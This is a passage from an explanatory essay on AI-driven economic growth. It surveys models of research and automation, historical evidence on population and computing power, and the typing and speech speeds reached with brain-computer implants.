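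Even 19.6% would be a thirteenfold acceleration, but this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lower the figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that these assumptions no longer clearly lead to a century of progress in a decade. So for very large numbers of copies, the exact value of λ matters less than whether a power law still describes research.

### A hundred million skilled immigrants

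Suppose 100 million highly skilled adults arrived in the United States at once, and had no more children than anyone else. For the first two to five years, growth in output per person might rise only to 2.5–4% a year, while the country built homes and workplaces for them. Growth might then be 4–6% a year for ten or twenty years before gradually returning to about 2%. When the newcomers retired, it might fall below its trend for about a decade.

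The idea production function gives a similar pattern. The world has roughly ten million researchers. If a tenth of the 100 million newcomers went into research, and they were additional people rather than existing researchers who had moved, the number of researchers would double and technology would eventually be 25% higher. If all of them did, technology would eventually be a little more than twice as high. In both cases growth would return to its old rate.

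People disagree about whether 100 million AI workers would be any different from immigrants. Energy and housing shortages and zoning rules would hold immigrants back, but AI workers would need data centers and power plants, which also take time to build. Immigrants would also have an advantage, since they could do physical work from the day they arrive.

The extra income that immigrants generate doesn't create more immigrants, but the income from AI workers can pay for chips to run more AI workers, which generate more income. Someone can therefore accept the whole forecast for the immigrants and still expect explosive growth from AI. The immigrants are a good model of a country that builds one enormous group of data centers and then stops, but a poor model of one that keeps reinvesting, unless energy or some other input stops it from expanding.

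### Whether a larger population only speeds up history

Faster discovery may not leave anyone better off if it comes from a larger population. Kuruc (2024), in *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, starts from the idea production function with no parallelization penalty and a constant share of people in research. Solving it for the level of technology gives

A^(1 − φ) = starting value + constant × person-years lived so far

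Calendar time no longer appears in the calculation. If a breakthrough comes after another 100 billion person-years, five billion people would need 20 years to reach it, and ten billion would need 10. Either way, people live 100 billion person-years without the breakthrough. The larger population goes through the same history in less time because both the ideas and the people arrive sooner.

With a parallelization penalty, a larger population adds person-years faster than it adds ideas, so each person-year comes with slightly worse technology than it would in a smaller population. Forests and rivers also renew at a fixed rate per year, so a larger population gets less from them per person. Some other effects favor a larger population. For example, if someone has to learn a rare skill afresh every 50 years, the effort per person is lower when more people live in those 50 years. Kuruc also allows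 that collaboration might outweigh duplication, which would put λ above 1.

The benefit of a larger population also depends on how humanity ends. If an asteroid will strike on a fixed date, a larger population means more people live before then, and the additional lives are the most prosperous ones. But if the danger comes from technology itself, faster progress also brings the danger sooner.

Kuruc's result concerns person-years in the order they occur in history. People who are already alive could still gain, because their remaining years would fall later in the sequence, when technology is better. The argument also doesn't carry over to machines, unless the AI systems have lives of their own that ought to count. AI systems that do research add ideas without adding people, so every human life would come with better technology than its place in the sequence would otherwise allow.

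### The Duplicator and digital people

The case for a very large effect depends on machines that can multiply. Karnofsky explores this case in *The Duplicator* by imagining a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks into it and two identical people walk out, each with all the original's memories and skills. Copies cost something to make, but their number is unlimited.

Karnofsky argues that before modern times, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Models with this loop predict that growth accelerates, although researchers dispute how well they fit the past. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output then made people wealthier instead of more numerous. The Duplicator would restore the loop, because extra output could again produce more people.

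In Karnofsky's example, a hundred people produce one unit each per year, it takes ten units to make a duplicate of one person, and productivity rises 5% a year. The population grows 10% a year at first. After about 47 years, each person produces ten units a year, enough to make one more person, so the population doubles every year and the growth rate is still rising. This holds even if the larger population doesn't come up with ideas any faster. In a version where the population grows exponentially, Karnofsky's spreadsheet runs for about a thousand years without the numbers becoming too large for it.

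The loop accelerates growth even though ideas get harder to find. Even if technology stopped improving, copies would produce enough to pay for more copies, and their number would grow exponentially. Better technology makes each copy more productive, which raises the growth rate. In the equations, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Karnofsky's loose extrapolation from past acceleration puts that date sometime in the next century. Since infinite output is impossible, he expects growth to run into limits on energy and materials, perhaps after a period in which the economy doubles every year or every month.

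A feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms without extra chips is harder to sustain. Each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's efficiency, and whether that happens inside AI companies is a separate empirical question.

Unlike a newborn, a copied expert needs no twenty-year upbringing, takes up none of a parent's time, and is certain to be talented at the work. A copy of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, could start the same day on an experiment the original had no time for. Other copies could spend years learning physics or computer science and then work with the rest.

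Karnofsky's sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, replaces the duplicates with detailed simulations of people on computers. These digital people could run much faster than a brain, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster, or slowly when computing is expensive. Someone could make hundreds of temporary copies, have each try a different way of learning a skill, and copy the most successful one. A manager could speed up a team that had fallen behind so that every part of the project was ready on time.

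Digital people would have no bodies. Karnofsky considers this a minor limitation because they only need to be able to increase the supply of computers. They could design better chips and solar panels and direct robots to do the mining and manufacturing. This is the weakest part of the argument because it requires robots that can take over a supply chain that today depends on a few very specialized companies. By definition, a digital person could do any desk work that the original person could, whereas developers of AI models have to show that their models can do each task.

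### The ceiling set by the remaining tasks

If machines can't do some of the work, the value of multiplying them depends on how well machine work replaces human work. Let M be the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, both set to 1 at the start. The constant-elasticity formula for output Y is

Y = [a × M^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *a* is the share of spending that goes to machine work at the start, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. M^ρ then shrinks toward zero as M grows, and only the human part is left:

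maximum output = H / (1 − a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, ten times as much machine work raises output to 1.82 times its starting level, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98 times, and no amount raises it above 2 times. The first tenfold increase makes machine work so plentiful that its share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, so the second tenfold increase adds only 9% to output.

| Share of work that machines do | Maximum output if σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.8 |
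|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 75% | 1.6 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter for decades, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling.

The ceilings in the table apply if people stay in their current jobs. If people can move from the tasks machines take over to the remaining ones, the ceiling rises to 1/(1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ)). At an elasticity of 0.5, the three ceilings become 4, 16 and 100. This is the optimistic limit, since a retrained accountant, for example, may not be very productive in a laboratory.

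MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields needn't hold back technology as a whole. Even if medicine stood still, mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few physical experiments could make a century's worth of progress. This holds if overall progress is the sum of progress across fields. But if people want better medicine and more theorems can't substitute for it, the elasticity of substitution is low and slow fields again put a ceiling on overall progress.

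In preliminary work on US data, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) finds that machine productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of people and general methods combined. In their account, automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They argue that the tasks still left to people, the weak links, limit the explosive growth that such machines might otherwise cause.

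### How fast machines would have to take over

Output can rise quickly even if a ceiling limits how far it can rise. A 16-fold increase over ten years is growth of 32% a year, while the same increase over a century is less than 3% a year.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu discussed how likely explosive growth would be once AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average yearly rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance, and Clancy 10 to 20%.

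Clancy bases the case against on a model in which inventing something requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines did half the tasks instantly and everyone moved to the other half, progress would only double in speed. Suppose ideas get harder, so each task needs 1% more work every year, but machines also take over 1% of the tasks every year. That frees enough people to do the extra work, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century well, because machines took over from dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, yet growth didn't accelerate.

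Besiroglu replies that scarce human work makes growth harder, but not impossible. He estimates that if AI can do 75% of tasks, ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human labor. The constant-elasticity formula gives the same result if the elasticity is about a third. At 0.5, three times as many digital workers would be enough. Below a third, no number would be enough unless people also moved to the tasks AI can't do.

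He also thinks that automating 75% of tasks could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that growth would be explosive if this happened over a few decades. The second claim doesn't hold for the lower part of that range. A 16-fold rise over thirty years is only about 10% growth a year, and it would have to happen within about fifteen years to reach 20%. A hundredfold rise could take 25 years and still reach about 20% a year.

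Clancy objects that the incentive to automate the remaining tasks has always existed. Wages and research spending have both risen enormously, but growth has not sped up. Besiroglu argues that AI is different because earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and engineers had to reorganize factories around them. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and investors can buy more compute far faster than they can train more engineers. He expected the world to have enough compute to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

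Clancy and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth most likely requires automation to speed up greatly or become complete. Clancy accepts that a machine able to do every task in innovation would create a feedback loop, but he doubts that machines will reach that point quickly enough.

### When growth follows compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen if automation became complete. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work done by computer-controlled machines. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

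Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. He suggests it may include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. It might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If some of it were left to people, the amount they did would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until using compute instead became profitable. People may keep some supplementary work, because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

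If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes

output = constant × (compute + the compute it would take to replace all workers)

People and computers are complements before AGI, but afterward their contributions add up, and a worker contributes as much as the compute that could do the same work. Engineers convert chips into people when they compare chips with brains, but this conversion measures how much the chips add to the economy only after AGI. As compute then grows, the human share of the total becomes tiny, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

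If compute also does the research, technology improves too. With no parallelization penalty, Restrepo's formula for long-run growth is

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/(1 − φ))

With Bloom and colleagues' figure of 3.1 for 1 − φ, output grows about 1.3 times as fast as compute. Compute would then need to grow a little over 20% a year for output to grow 30%, the usual threshold for transformative AI. Compute has recently more than doubled each year without raising output growth to 30%. In Restrepo's terms, this is because people still do much of the bottleneck work.

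How soon extra compute matters depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarcer. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, more chips lead directly to more automation, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. More chips don't bring a task's automation any closer when chips are already plentiful and nobody knows how to automate it.

Karnofsky's loop leads to an explosion to infinite output, but Restrepo finds no such explosion because he takes the growth rate of compute as given. If society instead spent a fixed share of output on chips at a constant price, better technology would raise output and society would buy more chips. Compute would then grow faster and faster, which would restore Karnofsky's loop.

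Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) worry in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that compute will grow too slowly. They note that yearly gains in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have since gained about 49% a year, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits. Rare minerals and other materials that neither labor nor compute can readily replace may also restrict growth.

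Even where AI can do a task, it may cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already handle. The study estimated that in many cases people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of running a language model of a given ability has fallen much faster, roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, it would fall as much in about six years as it would in twenty years of halving. But a company that automates a job also has to pay to adapt the system to its own work and check the results.

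Thompson and colleagues argue that AI might have a large effect without matching people at everything. It could be enough to automate a set of tasks whose growth can drive growth in the whole economy, if the remaining work is supplementary.

### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2025) models two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI only helps people, making each researcher 10 to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents can fully replace workers and researchers, and companies can add more agents by buying compute. Each agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in production and 1 to 20 in research. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities each time.

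| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.7 |

Tool World grows slowly because it still depends on the number of people. A brain-computer link that made researchers more productive would have much the same effect as the tools in this model, unless the link kept improving.

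Agent World grows much faster, but even its average is far below 30% a year. Some runs produce explosive growth, which pulls the average well above the median. Growth accelerates sharply mainly in runs where agents come to make up more than 90% of researchers. When they make up only 10 to 50%, the gain is small.

These figures are hard to read as a forecast. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, can fully replace human labor, and cause no disruption as they spread, all of which raise growth in Agent World. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy. But it limits growth by capping spending on new computing hardware at 10% of output and by not letting the price of compute fall below 1% of its 2025 level.

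The gap between the two worlds depended most on how many full-time agents a given amount of compute could run, which Sytsma let vary by a factor of a thousand. It also depended heavily on the share of output spent on compute and the agents' ability at research. In about 2% of the runs, agents were so inefficient and compute so scarce that Tool World grew slightly faster.

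## The historical record of larger populations and faster computers

Growth models rely on historical data. The world's population has grown about two-thousandfold since the end of the last Ice Age, and computers have become billions of times faster since the 1950s. Both records are hard to interpret because population, technology and wealth mostly rose together, so conclusions depend heavily on how a researcher separates their effects.

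### Population growth since the Ice Age

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested whether larger populations invent more. He assumed that for most of history, populations grew to the limit of what their technology could feed. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. The food limit then rises twice as fast, so the population should grow at twice the rate.

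Estimates of world population fit this pattern roughly until the 1960s:

| Year | World population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Growth then slowed because richer families had fewer children, which a fuller version of Kremer's model allows for.

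The table doesn't prove that more people caused faster invention, because when food limits the population, anything that speeds up invention, such as writing or trade, also leads to more people. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because inventions spread between them. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because it could use technology from everywhere.

Kremer therefore looked for places where people couldn't learn of inventions made elsewhere. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If all four started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometer, the largest had the most inventors. By 1500, their levels of technology followed the order of their land areas. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, which had cities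 and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia's hunters and gatherers had boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither of these, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On the even smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

If technology had nothing to do with population, the four regions would fall into this order by chance only 1 time in 24. But a larger land mass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and four regions are too few to separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of having more inventors. The model also predicts the size of the effect poorly. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, less than a sixth of the 0.36 in the estimate he used.

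### Does the long record show accelerating growth?

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, of the world economy, fitted a similar pattern to total output. Leaving out random shocks, his equation is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how well, and δ covers losses such as wear and forgotten knowledge. Growth is steady if B is zero, but speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. In the second case, once growth outpaces the losses, output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate before losses by about 46%.

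In the fitted model, output has a 50% chance of becoming infinite by 2047. Raising or lowering the uncertain early figures moves that date only to 2043 or 2050, but using population instead of output moves it to 2175.

An earlier calculation of this kind failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the trend in world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. On that day, there were about 8.3 billion people, and the number was growing by less than 1% a year. Births had fallen from about five per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

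Since 1960, growth has repeatedly been lower than Roodman's model predicted. The model also underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, as the model projects, but he takes the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* challenges the whole pattern. He doubts that one equation with a few fixed numbers could describe ten thousand years of very different economies, and he rejects Kremer's claim that growth was proportional to size. Growth may instead have jumped when people took up farming and again when they built factories, with no steady acceleration in between. He cites radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought separate accelerations in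 different regions. Roodman replied that growth accelerates as long as B is above zero, so rejecting Kremer's value of one doesn't rule out acceleration. But he accepted that growth may well have come in jumps.

The early data are too poor to decide between them. By one assessment, the population figure for 10,000 BC could be off by 100%, and the figure for AD 1 by 75%. Ancient incomes are even less certain. Roodman assumed a bare subsistence income in 10,000 BC and filled many of the later gaps by letting income rise with population. His early output figures therefore mostly reflect population figures, largely from the same atlas Kremer used, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Karnofsky's Duplicator argument draws on the accelerating pattern, and in his Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

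If past growth came in jumps, another jump could follow. The economist Robin Hanson modeled past growth as a series of eras, each with a steady growth rate, and suggested that in the next era the economy might double in days or weeks, though he was extrapolating from very few jumps. The case for explosive growth from AI also doesn't have to rest on ancient history, since investors can check as they go whether machines earn enough to pay for more machines.

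### How many more researchers steady progress takes

The number of researchers has risen greatly within living memory, and the data for this period are much better. Bloom and colleagues studied how much progress each researcher produces. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell by about 7% a year, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist (2020).

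Chip density doubled about 20 times in those four decades, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Crops have been much harder to improve. By the measure for corn mentioned earlier, once yields have doubled, keeping them growing at the same rate takes almost 150 times as many researchers.

For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues divided the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labor and equipment can't explain, by research effort. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. They found that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports, which means increasing it by about 5.5% a year. Effort has grown by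 only about 4% a year, which should have slowed growth.

This method attributes all productivity growth to measured research. If some of it came from better schools or management, research did even less than the estimate implies. The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. When Roodman adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages, the figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find rose from 3.1 to 4.0. At the higher figure, doubling research effort would eventually improve technology by 19% instead of 25%.

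### Eight million refugees in West Germany

After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany and raised its population by about a fifth. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters, 2022) uses their arrival to measure how a sudden increase in population affects an economy. In ordinary migration, people move to places with good prospects, so a researcher can't tell whether the newcomers caused the growth or followed it. These refugees couldn't choose where to settle, because the military governments sent them wherever there was housing. That was mostly in the countryside, since bombing had destroyed more than three-quarters of the homes in many cities. By 1950, refugees made up 40% of the population in some counties and hardly any in others.

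Peters followed about 500 counties for half a century. Incomes in counties with more refugees grew no faster than elsewhere up to 1950, but they grew faster in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The refugees had no farmland, so many took factory work, and new factories opened where they lived.

Comparing counties shows only how some did relative to others. To estimate the effect on the whole country, Peters built a growth model and adjusted it to reproduce the differences between counties. In this model, the refugees raised income per person by 10 to 15% after 25 years, according to his own summary in Microeconomic Insights, *The Long-Run Impact of Immigration on Local and Aggregate Productivity*.

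Ciccone and Nimczik (2024), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, a comment with the same main title as Peters's paper, showed that his estimates don't measure output per person. For 1957 to 1974, the official figures divided a county's output by its residents plus twice its net number of incoming commuters. Peters (2024) explained that he had meant to measure output per worker. Using newly digitized records, Ciccone and Nimczik still found that refugees raised output per worker in 1961 and 1970. The effect therefore still appears positive, but the 10 to 15% estimate is less certain.

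France kept most refugees out of its occupation zone in Germany until 1948, while the United States admitted them to the neighboring zone. In *The Long-Run Effects of Immigration*, Ciccone and Nimczik (2024) compared towns close to the line between the two zones, in what is now Baden-Württemberg. The line had never been a state border, and before the war the towns on either side were equally densely populated and equally rich. Since 1950 the American side has been more than 20% more densely populated. Today its output per worker is 13% higher, its hourly wages 8% higher and its rents 12% higher.

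The economists checked other possible causes of the gap, including a nearby highway, schooling, wartime damage and the policies of the two occupiers, and found no sign that any of them explained it. Towns with more people had more patents and better matches between workers and employers. This is good evidence that more people made a place more productive, although some of the gain may have come at the expense of towns across the line.

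The German gains are large compared with what the growth models predict. With Bloom and colleagues' figures, 20% more researchers worldwide would eventually improve technology by only about 6%. But most of the refugees weren't researchers, and much of the gain came from factories and larger local markets in a country that was rebuilding. The German figures also can't be applied directly to copies of an AI model, which don't buy goods as extra people do and so don't give companies the same reason to expand.

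### What more computing power bought

Computing power has grown far faster than any population, so the effects of increasing it are easier to see. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the compute | Share of variation in performance that compute accounts for | Data points |
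|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory oil drilling at sea | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% in a match. A chess program gains 242 rating points each time its compute increases tenfold, so gaining 484 points takes a hundred times the original compute, and gaining 726 takes a thousand times.

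The reason is easiest to see in chess, where a program looks ahead by working through possible moves and replies. If there are ten options at every turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means checking a million. Every two additional turns require checking a hundred times as many positions. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box means eight times as many boxes.

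The results for oil and proteins are weaker than for the other fields. Thompson and colleagues left out three other oil companies because their data were too sparse or looked wrong. The BP figure also accounts for the easy oil having already gone. For proteins, they went through about 200 papers but could work out the computing power used in only five.

A high share in the table doesn't prove that hardware caused the improvement, since almost anything that grew steadily over the same decades would fit well. For evidence of causation, Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' own tests. For example, the US weather agency, NOAA, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that extra compute helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the improvement, because programmers were also rewriting the software to make use of each new machine.

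### What better software did for chess

Chess is a good way to separate the effects of software from those of hardware, because old machines and old programs still run. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, using 480 specialized processors that examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a later experiment showing that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win.

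Old programs also play much better on new machines, so the 88% in the table can't be hardware's share alone. Software and hardware improved at the same time, so a researcher who compares results over time will credit whichever one they happen to measure. The modern program's advantage doesn't come purely from software either, because programmers test and tune such programs with far more computing power than anyone had in 1994.

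A faster computer does little for a program that can't use the extra speed. Around 1950, Alan Turing wrote a chess program that he had to carry out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. A computer from 2017 takes less than five milliseconds a move, at least 180,000 times faster, but the program still looks only two moves ahead.

Software mattered more in Go, where compute accounts for only about half the variation and a new search method made programs much stronger in 2006. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut had told the *New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. A computer did it 19 years later, after a series of new methods and with roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power.

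### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

Part of the explanation is that exponential growth in computing power often produces only modest improvements in results. NOAA's computing power grew by about 50% a year, but the error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or about 1.5% a year. Forecasts are also a small part of the economy. One estimate values all US weather forecasts at about $41 billion a year in 2021 dollars, less than 0.2% of the country's output, so even perfect forecasts would barely show up in national statistics.

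Computers also need other investments before they pay off. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that each dollar a company spends on computer hardware is associated with about ten dollars of extra company value. Since hardware alone is unlikely to be worth ten times its price, most of that value probably lies in the software, training and new ways of working that companies take years to build around it.

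The gains did eventually appear. According to studies that Thompson and colleagues cite, information technology accounted for nearly all the improvement in total factor productivity growth in the late 1990s, and more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974. Yet US growth stayed near its usual 2% a year. Computers seem to have kept growth going while other sources weakened, much as automation did in Clancy's account of the twentieth century.

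### From narrow machines to general ones

By one estimate, even the earliest numerical weather forecasts would have needed 204,800 people to do the calculations by hand. NOAA's computing power has since grown nearly a trillionfold, so matching its machines' arithmetic by hand would now take far more people than have ever lived. Three-day forecasts are about twice as accurate as they were in 1972.

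But these machines ran programs for a single kind of work. Deep Blue's chips were built for chess, and after it beat Kasparov there was little reason to buy a bigger chess machine, so spending on chess computers fell. The owner of a general AI system can move it to another job when more compute stops helping with the first. Each task might still show the diminishing returns that Thompson and colleagues found, while the number of tasks machines do keeps growing.

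A general AI system could also do some of the work around the calculation, such as writing new software, training staff or redesigning the office. This work limited the gains from earlier computers. Computers could do little of it before the recent AI models, so the productivity record of the past fifty years does not show how much automating it could help.

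## Trials and experiments on linking people to machines

Brain-computer links have a much shorter record than population growth or computers. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 trial participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), citing a company post. To measure speed, researchers have timed a small number of people with paralysis as they type, speak or move a cursor through a link. Comparing their results with how fast healthy people type, talk and read gives a rough idea of how much a link could add.

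### From neurons to keystrokes

When someone tries to move a finger, neurons in the motor cortex fire in a particular pattern, even if a damaged spinal cord stops the command from reaching the hand. A surgeon can place tiny electrodes among these neurons to record their activity. Neuralink's implant has more than 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair, and a robot inserts the threads, according to *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* from UCLH, the London hospital group running the British trial.

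A program called a decoder uses brain signals to predict what a person is trying to do. Researchers train it on signals recorded while the person attempts known movements or words. The decoder mostly detects attempts to move or speak, not thoughts in general.

BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, used this method for typing. The participant looks at an ordinary keyboard on a screen and tries to move a finger up, down or into a curl to choose each letter. The decoder turns the attempted movements into letters, and a language model corrects the result by predicting likely words. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* reports that participants could calibrate the system with as few as 30 sentences. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

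That participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, and typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The system needs recalibrating before each use, and two people are too few to show how well it would work for others. But progress has been quick. *Implantable BCIs for Restoring Communication* (Willett, 2025) reports that in 2017, people using implants to move a cursor to one letter at a time typed about 8 words a minute.

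### Implants that decode speech

Speech is faster than typing, so several teams have placed electrodes in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. In 2023 one team reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The faster system got about a quarter of the words wrong.

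The longest test so far took place in the home of Casey Harrell, a man with ALS (named in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*). Over nearly two years he used his implant for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in June 2026, reports that he communicated 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 words a minute. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of them right. In everyday use, he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

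At 56 words a minute, two million words take about 580 hours to say, or 15% of the time he used the device. He also used it to control a cursor, but much of the remaining time must have gone to listening, reading and thinking, which a faster decoder wouldn't shorten.

Neuralink has since reported a higher speed of 75 words a minute, which one participant with ALS reached in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. These figures come from a company post relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink hasn't published a full paper or explained what the participant was asked to say, so the result is hard to compare with Harrell's two years of daily use. The trial will include about six people, and its main purpose is to test safety.

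### How engineers compute the bit rate

Words per minute can't measure how well someone controls a cursor, so engineers also measure the bit rate, the amount of information conveyed per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits, the number of such questions needed to identify the choice.

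Researchers usually test cursor control on a grid, where the participant has to select whichever square lights up. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, report bit rates of this kind. A common formula is

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time in seconds

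The formula subtracts wrong selections because a person typing would have to delete them, and it uses N − 1 because one square would have to serve as the delete key. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits, so 8 bits per second is about 49 correct selections a minute.

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, a record at the time for a human controlling a cursor with an implant, and later reached 8.0, according to Neuralink (2024). A later participant exceeded 10 within his first week. Able-bodied people using a mouse typically reach 8 to 10, according to company figures reported by Tesla North. The best implant users can therefore already point about as fast as people with working hands. If hands limit people's speed, bypassing them might eventually allow much higher rates, but these results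 don't yet show that.

Text is usually assumed to carry about one bit per character, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. At five characters a word, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing and clicking with an implant, 2017 | 8 | 0.7 |
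| BrainGate's finger typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's speech implant, one participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Inner speech | 380 | 32 |

The last row uses the speed of thought that Epoch AI assumed when it counted digital workers. The figures ignore errors, so the implants' true rates are somewhat lower. The figures also aren't comparable with the cursor results, because the squares on a grid light up at random, while the letters in a sentence don't.

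### Two hundred bits per second in a sheep

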